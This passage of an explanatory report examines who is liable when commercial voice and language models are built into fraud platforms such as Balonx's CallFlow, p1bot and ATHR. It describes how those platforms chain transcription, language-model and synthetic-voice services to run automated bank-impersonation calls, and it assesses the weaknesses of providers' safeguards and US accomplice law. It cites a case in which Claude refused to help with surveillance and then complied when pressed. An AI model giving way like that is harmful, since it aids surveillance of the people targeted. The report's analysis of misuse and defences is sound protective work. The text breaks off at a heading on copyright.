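# Who is liable when commercial AI models are built into fraud platforms

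## How commercial speech and language models end up inside fraud platforms

A fraud platform is software or an online service that criminals build and sell to other criminals for committing fraud. Older platforms supply copies of bank websites that collect passwords. Some newer ones also phone victims and talk to them in an artificial voice. The people who build these platforms rarely make the voice themselves. They buy it, along with the language model that generates its replies, from ordinary AI companies whose other customers run call centres or record audiobooks. A victim who loses money to such a call has little hope of recovering it from the caller, who is usually anonymous and often abroad. The AI company is easier to find and has money. It is still largely unsettled whether the law makes such a company pay, and whether the prospect of paying would lead it to guard its models better.

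The operator of Balonx Sistema, a Mexican fraud platform that the security company Group-IB described in August 2026, built the platform and rents it by the week to affiliates, the criminals who use it on victims. He does not have to rob anyone directly. An affiliate working alone pays 3,000 pesos a week (about $173 at the exchange rate Group-IB used) and may connect two devices. For 6,000 pesos, an office gets up to eight subordinate accounts, and its boss decides which banks each subordinate may target. The operator approves every new affiliate personally and collects the rent through a cryptocurrency exchange. Group-IB, which was able to examine the platform because the operator's code had leaked, estimated that he earned about 1.73 million pesos, or $99,000, from twelve steady subscribers.

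Balonx is mostly a set of fake bank pages, which the affiliate can change while the victim is looking at them, and a malicious phone app. The telephone part, CallFlow, is a separate module with its own login, and it uses four AI components from two companies. Ordinary office telephone software places the call. When somebody answers, OpenAI's transcription model Whisper turns the person's speech into text. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, then writes a reply in the role of a bank employee. A synthetic voice from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in speech models, reads the reply aloud, with an OpenAI voice as backup. The process repeats each time the person speaks. Nobody on the fraudsters' side has to talk, though a manager can listen in.

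By default, CallFlow has 30 call channels, enough for 30 simultaneous conversations. Group-IB writes that a single operator could run hundreds, which would take more channels than the default. It also reports that Balonx has captured the credentials and financial details of more than 1,100 people since at least October 2025. That count covers the whole platform, including its web pages, and not just people deceived by the automated calls.

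Group-IB asserts that most victims could not tell the voice on these calls from a human operator's, but it did not test this. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) presented 4,100 US adults with scam scenarios made with leading voice models, and up to 36% would or might have complied. The share of real calls that succeed must be far lower, because people in an experiment have no savings at stake and have already agreed to listen. However, a caller who pays cents per attempt does not need a high success rate.

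### Two other platforms, and an uncertain label

Before CallFlow, a phishing kit from a group calling itself GXC Team offered affiliates an AI voice caller that phoned victims and posed as their bank. It ran for nearly two years, and Spanish authorities attribute losses of millions of euros to the group, according to Group-IB.

p1bot, a platform for "press 1" scams that rents for $399 a month, includes commercial voices as a standard feature. In these scams, a recorded message warns of a problem with the victim's account, and anyone who presses 1 reaches the scammer. *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* (Help Net Security) reports that the security firm Mirage Security read the platform's unprotected code and found a menu of 23 ElevenLabs voices in English, French and Spanish. ("Vishing" is voice phishing, the use of calls to trick people out of credentials.) Affiliates do not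 need an ElevenLabs account, because the menu runs on the platform operator's accounts. They type a message, save the clip and play it during a call. p1bot is more primitive than CallFlow because it does not hold a conversation. The speech provider also receives a different pattern of requests, with short texts arriving before the calls from a few accounts that many criminals share.

Mirage Security reported the accounts to ElevenLabs. Mirage's chief executive, Ross Lazerowitz, says ElevenLabs' security team responded quickly, investigated and took action. ElevenLabs declined to comment on the case to Help Net Security, so the only account of its response comes from Mirage, which had no obvious reason to flatter it.

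The third platform, ATHR, costs $4,000 plus 10% of profits, so its seller earns money from each theft. It gets victims to make the call themselves by sending an email that looks like a security alert from a well-known company and contains a phone number. Callers reach either a human or an AI agent working through a ten-part script that ends with a request for a verification code. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), by the email-security company Abnormal AI, includes screenshots of the control panel, one of which shows 243 interactions and 12 active sessions.

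ATHR's settings page has the label "ATHR TTS, model: Sonic 3" (TTS stands for text-to-speech), which suggests that the platform uses Cartesia's speech model of that name. But Abnormal AI named no vendor, and the platform's operator could have put any label in the software. Even if the label is accurate, it doesn't show how the operator got the model, because Cartesia is not the only company that offers it. AWS announced in February 2026 that its cloud customers could use Sonic 3 (*Cartesia Sonic 3 text-to-speech model is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*), and Together AI also offers it through its own interface (*Cartesia Sonic-3*).

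Lazerowitz's comment on p1bot probably holds for all of these platforms: the criminals subscribe to the same AI services as everyone else instead of developing their own. None of the published findings suggests that any of the AI companies meant to help fraudsters. Below, "model provider" means a company that develops a speech or language model and offers it to customers without intending to help fraudsters.

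### What the loss figures count

Two American totals come up again and again in this debate, and neither measures losses to automated scam calls.

The smaller figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's internet-crime centre. It counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses in the report. Investment scams account for $632 million of that, and typically involve fake celebrity endorsements and mass-produced chat messages. "Distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million. A call like CallFlow's would most likely be classed as phishing and spoofing, the FBI's category for messages and calls that pretend to come from a real company and ask for credentials. AI-related losses in that category were $10.3 million.

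The $893 million total is much too large as a measure of scam calls. It is probably too small as a measure of AI in fraud, because a complaint counts only if it mentions AI, and victims who thought the voice was a real person's wouldn't mention it. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams. Politicians have used the number more loosely. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs and three other voice-cloning companies to ask how they deter scammers. The Joint Economic Committee's announcement, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), puts the $893 million in its subheading, though the body says the sum covers scams involving AI "in general".

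Many victims never report fraud. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this and estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025, a figure reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have scaled everything up by roughly the same factor. This adjusts for victims who don't report, but not for those who report without knowing that AI was involved.

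Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency. The figure covers scams by people who posed as banks, government offices or romantic partners by text, email, social media or phone, with or without AI. Among scammers who posed as businesses, those who posed as banks took the most. The FTC received more than one million reports, according to its consumer alert (FTC, 2026), so the average loss per report was a little under $3,500. The agency does not say how much of the money was lost through phone calls or to automated systems. In 2024, phone calls were the second most common way for fraudsters to make contact, after email.

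Adding the two totals could count the same loss twice, because the FTC database includes reports from police and other agencies as well as from consumers. Neither total provides much information about Mexico, where Balonx operates. The best available number there is a count of cases. *El 52% de los usuarios recibe llamadas no deseadas* (Fuentes, 2026) reports about 558,900 telephone frauds in 2025, without a breakdown by technology.

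### Who can see the fraud, and who can stop it

Several other parties, some of them criminal but most not, stand between the company that trains a model and the person who loses money. The table shows what each party can ordinarily observe when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's own computers.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Account and payment details; the text or audio that the customer sends; volume and timing | A single request, or the whole account |
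| Reseller (a company that offers another company's model) | Its customer's identity, payments and usage; sometimes content | The customer's access through that reseller |
| Telephone carrier | Numbers, times and lengths of calls; which customer or carrier passed them on | Particular calls, or the customer's service |
| Platform operator | Affiliates, campaigns and results | The whole platform |
| Affiliate | Its own victims and takings | Its own campaign |
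| Bank | Logins, devices and transfers on its customer's account | A login or a payment |
| Victim | The call itself | The call, by hanging up |

Only the two criminal parties see the whole operation. Each lawful business sees part of it, and that part often looks innocent. A real bank's fraud department also calls people about suspicious payments, and it may well use an artificial voice. A speech provider that receives the sentence "we have noticed an unusual transaction" cannot tell whether a bank or a thief sent it without finding out who the customer is.

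Phone carriers can notice that one customer is making thousands of short calls, but they do not normally listen to them, and a call may cross several networks before it reaches the victim. The number on the victim's screen can be false. Group-IB (2025) says the combination of AI voices and faked caller numbers makes these frauds so well targeted. The bank gets involved late, when the thief logs in or the money starts to move, and a login with the right password and code looks like the customer's own.

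How much a model provider can see also depends on which component it supplies. In a system like CallFlow, the speech provider receives only the words that the false bank employee will say. A company hosting the transcription model receives the victim's words. The language-model provider sees the most because it receives the running transcript and the instructions telling the model whom to impersonate. If OpenAI hosted all three of its components in CallFlow, both sides of every conversation passed through its computers. Whether any person or automatic check reviewed them is a separate question, as is how long a provider keeps such data.

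Resellers further limit what a provider can see. When a cloud company offers a provider's model, the provider may know nothing about the customer using it. A fraud operator can also use a stolen account, in which case the name on the bill is that of an innocent person.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run them. The developer might learn that somebody downloaded the files, but it never receives the prompts, has no account to close, and cannot recall copies. It has to address misuse before release, through how it trains the model or by deciding whether to publish it. A licence can forbid fraud, but fraudsters will ignore it. However, many people who use open-weight models rent the computers to run them on, and the company that rents out those computers can close their accounts.

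OpenAI sells Whisper transcription as a hosted service and has also published the model's files for anyone to use. Group-IB identified Whisper as the model but did not establish which of the two CallFlow relied on. OpenAI could have cut the module off from transcription only if the module used the hosted service.

A platform operator who loses a hosted account may switch to an open-weight model. Replacing the language model would not be hard, because freely downloadable models have long since caught up with GPT-4o-mini, which was a cheap, modest model when it appeared. But most operators who could have switched seem not to have done so. A hosted service saves them from running their own machines, and p1bot's menu suggests that they also value ready-made voices. Closing accounts therefore hinders them somewhat, though it is hard to establish how much.

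### The legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, and a single fraudulent phone call can create both criminal and civil liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, seeking punishment, and in a US or English court it must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a victim or public agency sues, usually for compensation or a penalty and sometimes for an order to stop the conduct. It generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not.

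The affiliate who deceives the victim bears primary liability because he commits the wrong himself. A model provider deceived nobody, so lawyers first look to secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping with, or profiting from, someone else's wrong. The best-known form is aiding and abetting, which means intentionally helping another person commit a crime or a civil wrong. A law may also treat the provider's own conduct as wrongful, such as selling a carelessly designed product. The provider's liability is then primary, even though someone else committed the fraud, and proving it often requires less evidence of what the company knew.

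Lawyers call what a person knew or wanted their mental state. The most serious is purpose, which means wanting the fraud to succeed. Next is knowledge, where a provider is aware that a customer is defrauding people but would be content if the customer stopped and kept paying. Recklessness is less serious and means going ahead despite an obvious risk. If someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, American lawyers call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equal to knowledge. Negligence is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, whatever the person knew or intended. Every large provider must know that some of its customers are criminals, but this is much less than knowing that a particular customer is one, and legal systems differ on how specific the knowledge must be for a claimant to succeed.

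A careless defendant is liable for negligence only if it owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to be careful for that person's sake. Drivers owe this duty to pedestrians, but it is much less clear whether an AI company owes it to a stranger whom its customer phones, because courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime.

The last issue is causation, the link between the defendant's conduct and the loss. Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened anyway. A provider will answer that it would have, because the operator would have bought a voice elsewhere. That argument is stronger where substitutes are easy to find, but it has the awkward consequence that if every provider can make it, none of them caused the loss. Courts also ask whether the link is close enough to make liability fair, and a deliberate crime by someone else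 in between is a traditional reason for deciding that it is not.

### An invented case

The following case is made up because too many facts about real platforms are unknown to test legal rules on them. An operator runs a service that resembles CallFlow and makes 10,000 calls a month in the name of a bank. The operator pays a speech provider and a language-model provider a combined $3,000 a month, and both providers host their models. In one month, 30 people each lose $4,000, a total of $120,000.

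The operation is small. If the average call lasted three minutes, a system with 30 channels could complete all 10,000 calls in about 17 hours. Three calls in a thousand succeed, and the $4,000 loss from each is close to the FTC's average for imposter scams. The two providers earn 30 cents a call in fees, and victims lose $40 for every dollar of those fees. Closing the account would cost the providers $3,000 a month and might save victims $120,000 a month if the operator found no replacement. If the operator found one within a day, closing the account would save victims almost nothing.

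The case has three versions, which differ only in what the provider knows and does. The unaware provider knows in general that criminals misuse services like its own, but has no specific sign that this customer's account is being used for fraud.

The warned provider has received a credible, specific report about the account before the month begins and keeps serving the account anyway. The report might come from a security firm that has examined the platform's code. ElevenLabs would not fit this description in the p1bot case because, according to Lazerowitz, it acted on the report.

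The participating provider knows that its customer's business is fraud and adapts or promotes its service for that use. It might tune a voice to sound more like a bank's staff when the operator asks, or advertise where affiliates gather. Such a company is no longer an ordinary model provider and comes close to being one of the fraudsters.

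## What providers do to keep fraudsters out, and how well it works

A company that hosts its own model can try to stop fraudsters by questioning customers when they sign up, refusing particular requests, monitoring and closing accounts, and finally taking offenders to court. The evidence on how well these measures work is limited to a few small tests by outsiders, some of them old, and providers' own reports of fraudsters they caught. No provider seems to publish the share of fraudulent accounts it catches, and any such figure would be a guess because providers cannot count the accounts they miss.

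### Checks at sign-up

A provider can ask a new customer for anything from an email address to a passport and company papers. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports in March 2025, examined six services that clone a person's voice from a recording. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn in the technology site The Register. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone. That is a trivial barrier, as Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* points out, though a payment leaves a record that a free account does not. The companies may have tightened their checks since.

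Stricter checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. They also shut out people who cannot easily produce documents, such as a student trying out an idea or a small firm in a country whose registers the provider cannot search. The checks stop careless fraudsters and give the police a lead on some of the others, but careful fraudsters can buy an identity. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described fraud cases that included services using AI to supply synthetic identities.

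Fraud platforms such as p1bot weaken the check further, because only the operator has to pass it. In the example case, the operator passes one check at each of two providers and can then place 10,000 calls a month. Sometimes a criminal can avoid the checks entirely by using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole an API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks.

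### Consent to clone a voice

Consumer Reports mainly tested whether a customer could clone the voice of someone who had not agreed to it. Its researchers used existing recordings of a colleague, according to IT Brew (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or give a similar assurance, that they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI required a recording made on the spot, but the researchers easily got past that. Descript required a spoken statement of consent, which NBC Miami described as the only one of the six safeguards that was even "somewhat effective".

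Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the researchers relied partly on what the companies told them, and that not every company answered. But the result fits an earlier one. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* surveyed eight cloning tools and found that most made little or no effort to establish consent.

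ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it also used a "voice CAPTCHA", a spoken test for the user, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block does not stop a fraudster from cloning the voice of a private person, such as a victim's nephew. A live test protects private people better, but some honest customers cannot pass one. For example, someone who has lost the ability to speak through illness may want a clone made from old recordings.

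Consent checks do not apply to a voice that belongs to no real person. CallFlow, for example, uses the voice of an invented bank employee named Carolina, according to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026). ElevenLabs offers thousands of ready-made voices, Speechify more than 1,000 and LOVO more than 500, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

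How much this gap matters depends on the scam. Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned a representative sample of American adults who use the internet to 37 conditions based on five scam stories. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript and rated it on five-point scales. They also interviewed 12 people at greater length. Across the five stories, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure.

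The highest compliance rate, 36%, was for a call from a supposed sister in distress, in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs. The story closest to CallFlow's was a call in the name of a card company. The odds of complying with the sister were 5.33 times as high, which would put compliance with the card-company call at around 10%. A call from fake Gmail support did no better. A working consent check on voice cloning would therefore block the most persuasive call in the experiment but not the cheaper, more impersonal ones.

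### Refusals and filters

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and many providers add filters, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs. Both work from the content of a request. A language-model provider can read the instruction to impersonate a bank's fraud department, but the telephone software dials the number, so the provider does not know who is being called. It cannot tell whether that person is a customer who asked the bank to call back or someone whose name was on a stolen list.

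Heiding's team generated its scam recordings and transcripts with six voice models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs, so any filters those companies ran did not block the material. But the team was testing listeners, not filters, and a handful of scripts is much harder for a provider to notice than thousands of calls from one account.

Anthropic is fairly frank about refusals that failed. In one case in its 2026 report, Claude refused to help Chinese security officials with surveillance, then complied when they pressed further. In another, it complied over many sessions. Claude refused an Iranian group's explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but Anthropic found that its safeguards let through many of the group's requests to build surveillance software. None of these cases involves fraud, but fraud platforms present the same difficulty, because a request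 to write a login page or connect a phone line looks like ordinary programming, whoever makes it.

A simpler filter, which Consumer Reports recommended, looks for the wording of known scams. In the April 2026 letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Hassan asked whether ElevenLabs blocks phrases that scammers commonly use, and how often it updates the list. But scammers may not be the people who use those phrases most. Banks quote them in warnings, and worried people paste suspicious messages into a chatbot to ask whether they are genuine. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to spot scams as to run them. That estimate makes the company look good, but even if the true ratio were one to one, a crude filter would block as many potential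 victims as criminals.

A more promising idea comes from Hassan's letters, in which she asked whether ElevenLabs detects users who create a voice to pose as a bank or government official. A provider could require any account whose scripts claim to come from a bank to show that it works for that bank. In the example case, the speech provider turns the same bank's name into audio up to 10,000 times a month for a customer with no connection to the bank. The burden would fall mostly on outside call centres that work for banks, which would have to prove the relationship only once per client. The check would do nothing about scams in which the caller poses as a relative or lover, and it would require providers to look at what their business customers are saying.

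### Watching the account over time

Requests that seem innocent individually may look suspicious together, so providers can monitor volume, timing, payment details and links between accounts as well as content.

An account's full activity can reveal fraud that a single request might not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that ran investment, romance, gambling and false-police scams at the same time. Much of the work was translation, which millions of honest people also use ChatGPT for. But the network also made images of forged passports and legal notices, and some of its users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. OpenAI banned the accounts. It concluded from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who lost thousands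 of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

OpenAI has published several similar cases. In one, described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages they prompted by hand. *Scam operations* (October 2025) reported bans on networks that had probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic's 2026 report covers bans between December 2025 and August 2026, and its fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps.

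These reports show what fraudsters do with the models, but they are poor evidence of how many get caught. Anthropic says it picked notable and novel cases instead of typical ones. Google Cloud says voice phishing made up 23% of the cloud-related security incidents in its *M-Trends 2026* report, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the attackers used Gemini, Google's own model, or lost access to it.

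The OpenAI cases also concern people using ChatGPT, where a scammer's research, drafting and office gossip can all be in one place. CallFlow sends its requests automatically, and they contain little except the calls themselves. It also divides the work between two companies. OpenAI described a similar pattern in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), writing that people who abuse its models may use other companies' models at different points in their work.

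Monitoring reduces honest customers' privacy. A clinic or bank that uses a model on its phone lines hands its customers' conversations to the provider. Some businesses negotiate terms under which the provider keeps none of their data, which leaves it with much less to search for patterns of fraud.

### Marking synthetic audio

A provider can mark the audio it generates with a watermark (a signal in the sound that people cannot hear) or a signed label in the file. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it was adding signed labels under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Marking has little downside for honest customers. But a phone call transmits the sound, not the file, so the label never reaches the victim. A watermark might survive the call, but the victim has no way to check for it. Hassan asked ElevenLabs whether the public or the police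 can detect its marks.

Another approach is to train software to recognise artificial speech, marked or not. ElevenLabs has supplied data to Reality Defender, which makes such detectors, and its voices make up about 20% of Reality Defender's training data, according to Biometric Update. Reality Defender's technology chief called the effect of the partnership "transformative", but he cited more data and more languages rather than any measure of how often the detector is right.

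It is also doubtful that a warning would help much. In the Heiding experiment, participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, because they tended to suspect any caller of being an AI. The best predictor of whether they would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought it was a machine. In interviews, several people said that something in the artificial voices made them wary, and that the same words seemed less suspicious on paper. A reliable mark might therefore protect some people, but less so as genuine banks also use artificial voices and customers get used to them.

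Marking may be more useful after the fraud. A victim who recorded the call usually knows only a phone number, not which company generated the voice. If investigators can detect a mark in the recording, they could at least find out which provider to contact.

### Reports from outside, and closing the account

Some of the best information comes from outside the provider. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that started its investigation of the Cambodian network, and Mirage Security found p1bot's accounts in code that ElevenLabs could not ordinarily see. Such a report can put a previously unaware provider on notice, so companies have a reason to handle it well and, perhaps, a reason not to make reporting too easy. They also have to verify it, since anyone could falsely report a competitor's call centre.

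Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, all of which had been in the Proof News survey two years earlier. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how it keeps them from coming back, when it tells the police, and whether its contracts settle who is liable when a customer misuses the product. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, ElevenLabs replied that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and both automated and human review, but it gave no numbers. The other three did not respond immediately, and no company seems to have published its answers since. Speechify now faces a complaint from the Consumer Federation of America.

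The effect of a ban depends on how the criminal was using the model. If he was using it to build something, a ban comes too late to stop what he has already finished. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to develop a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on other models on local computers, and Anthropic acknowledged that the ban did not affect it. CallFlow is more vulnerable to a ban because it needs a model for every sentence of every call. Closing its accounts stops the calls until the operator finds a new account or supplier. Providers try to make it harder for banned users to get new accounts. Anthropic tracks what it calls the actors' "digital signatures", and OpenAI says it took steps to keep the Cambodian network out but does not say how well they worked.

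The Heiding study estimates how much such interruptions would hurt fraudsters. A fraudster paying a human caller American wages would lose about $27 an hour. Of the six AI models, Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, and the others would lose money. Building the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. An ElevenLabs caller would need to make calls continuously for 226 days to earn that back.

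On those figures, a ban every few weeks or a modest rise in costs might put a fraudster out of business. But if the estimate is for one conversation at a time, as the hourly profits suggest, CallFlow's 30 channels would recover the same sum in about a week. Platform operators also spread the cost of building over many affiliates, and they keep their software when they lose an account. In the example case, which uses invented numbers, victims lose about $240 per hour of calling if calls last three minutes. An operator taking in anything close to that would readily pay much more for a new account.

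Suspension harms innocent customers more than any other safeguard. A mistaken ban stops a legitimate call centre from using the model until someone at the provider reviews its appeal, whereas a filter error affects only one request.

### Suing the fraudsters

On 12 June 2026 Google went further than closing accounts and sued a suspected Chinese group called Outsider Enterprise in federal court in New York. The group sold "plug-and-play" software for building phishing sites, according to Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*. That makes the group the operator of a fraud platform and its customers affiliates. Google alleges that the network sent 2.5 million text messages with fraudulent links to Android users, and connected the group to 9,000 fake websites and more than a million web addresses, according to The News International's *Google files lawsuit against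 Chinese cybercrime group over Gemini AI abuse* (2026). The messages, sent over two weeks in May, posed as warnings from Google and other familiar brands.

Law360 reports over 100,000 victims, while The News International reports hundreds of thousands. Google does not estimate the money lost in its complaint.

The headlines also made Gemini's part sound larger than it was, as in Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). In the complaint, Google alleges that the scammers encouraged one another to use Gemini to write the code for their websites. Cutting the group off from Gemini would therefore not take down any existing sites. Google also worked with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to block the texts, which probably protected people soonest.

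Google's lawsuit against people in China is useful mainly for the court order it could produce, since the defendants are unlikely to turn up or pay. Google is seeking an injunction, as Dent reports in *Google sues Chinese scammers using Gemini AI for fraud* (2026), and American companies that register web addresses or host sites will generally obey one even if the defendants do not. Google is also promoting new legislation on AI scams.

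Few providers could sue scammers as Google did. A suit takes money, a group large enough to be worth suing, and a good idea of who is in it. Google also had its own grievance, because the scammers were using its name. The case is less obvious for a speech company whose synthetic voice was used to impersonate a bank. Suing also has a drawback, because the complaint puts what the provider had learned about the misuse of its model on the public record, where a victim's lawyer can read it.

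## Accomplice liability in US law: knowledge, intent and assistance

Under US accomplice law, an AI provider is usually liable for a customer's fraud only if it knew about the fraud, but knowledge alone is seldom enough. Prosecutors also have to show that the provider meant to help the fraud succeed. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has made this intent harder to prove against a company that sells the same service to everyone.

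### What prosecutors and victims have to prove

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who aids or abets a federal crime can be punished as though they had committed it. A model provider convicted over calls like CallFlow's would therefore be guilty of wire fraud, the federal crime of using phone lines or the internet in a scheme to defraud.

To convict an AI provider as an accomplice, prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the fraud, but they need not catch that person, which helps when the platform operator is anonymous and abroad. They must also prove that the provider took an affirmative step that furthered the crime and intended to make the crime easier to commit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously restated these requirements of act and intent in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a case about guns. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on a 1938 formula by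 the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

A provider may know that a particular customer is a fraudster without wanting the fraud to succeed. But juries cannot observe a company's intentions and have to infer them from what it knew and did, so most of the argument is about how strongly knowledge indicates intent.

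The Supreme Court came close to answering that in Rosemond v. United States (2014), a case about a drug deal in which someone fired a gun. It said that a person who actively takes part in a crime, with full knowledge of what the crime involves, intends it. But in a footnote it declined to say whether the same is true of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the weapon. The warned provider in the example case is in much the same position as that owner.

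A victim who sues has, in principle, less to prove than a prosecutor. No general federal law lets fraud victims sue an accomplice, so the claim would usually arise under state law. Many states follow a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law. The rule makes a defendant liable if it knows that someone else's conduct is wrongful and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The victim does not have to prove that the provider wanted the fraud to succeed.

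The best-known application is Halberstam v. Welch (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar and kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. When he killed a homeowner during a burglary, a federal appeals court held her liable for the death, although she had known nothing about it. To decide whether her help was substantial, the court considered:

- the nature of the wrong
- the amount of help
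- whether she was present
- her relationship to the wrongdoer
- her state of mind
- how long she had helped

In the example case, some of these factors favor liability and others weigh against it. The speech provider supplies every word the victim hears, on every call, for as long as the account lasts. But its relationship with the operator is an ordinary one between vendor and customer, and if nobody has warned it, its state of mind is innocent.

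State courts disagree about whether an ordinary commercial service can count as substantial assistance. In Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary bank transactions can, if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. A victim of the example platform would want to sue in a state with that rule.

One case of this sort has already involved an AI supplier. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother who blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide also sued Google, partly because it had given the app's maker access to its cloud computers, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim that Google had aided the app's maker go forward, and the parties later settled. But the app maker's founders were former Google employees, and the mother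 alleged that Google knew the risks of their technology from its own research, whereas model providers rarely know their customers that well.

### Sugar, morphine and social media

United States v. Falcone, an early case on supplier liability, involved merchants who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people running illegal stills. Hand's court reversed the merchants' convictions in 1940, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal later that year. In Hand's view, a seller who knows that a buyer will use his goods to commit a crime is liable only if he also promotes the crime and makes it "his own".

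Three years later, in Direct Sales Co. v. United States, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much by weight. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, and it continued after the Bureau of Narcotics told it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

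The Court also distinguished morphine from sugar because the law restricted who could have morphine, and orders of that size had no innocent explanation. A synthetic voice is much closer to sugar, since anyone may buy one and 10,000 calls a month is an ordinary volume for a call centre.

The modern cases start with Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute that allows suits against accomplices. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but did too little to remove the group. The Court used the Halberstam factors as a guide to whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong, but warned against treating them as a checklist. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for a modest amount of help,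 and vice versa.

The Court ruled unanimously against the relatives. The companies treated ISIS like a billion other users, and the Court called the relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The relatives also could not connect the platforms to the particular attack. A plaintiff who wants to hold a company responsible for a whole category of wrongs, without tying its help to any one of them, must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The Court suggested, however, that a supplier might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

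Smith & Wesson is the most useful of these decisions for AI companies, because Mexico's complaint was largely about missing safeguards. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers for crimes others commit with their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers. Mexico alleged that they failed to restrain dealers' sales practices, made guns with serial numbers that criminals could remove, and designed models to appeal to cartel members, such as a Colt pistol named "El Jefe".

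Most of these complaints have a close equivalent in a speech company's business. Loose supervision of dealers resembles loose checks at sign-up, and failing to make serial numbers that survive filing resembles failing to make watermarks that survive a phone call. The Court found that neither of the manufacturers' omissions made them accomplices, even though responsible companies might well do more. Cartels may want the pistols, but so may millions of law-abiding buyers. A provider could likewise answer a victim's complaint about a warm Mexican-accented voice that suited a fake bank employee by pointing out that real banks want that voice too.

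Mexico mainly argued that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers whom they knew to be selling illegally. Kagan doubted that this alone could amount to aiding and abetting under the Court's earlier decisions. The Court did not have to decide the question, because Mexico had not made the allegation plausible. The manufacturers sold to distributors, not dealers, and Mexico had not named the bad dealers or given reason to think the companies knew who they were.

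That reasoning protects a model provider whose customers come through a reseller. If a fraud operator buys a voice from a cloud company, the developer is two levels up the supply chain, as the gun makers were. A provider that bills the operator directly is more exposed to liability.

### What carries over from copyright

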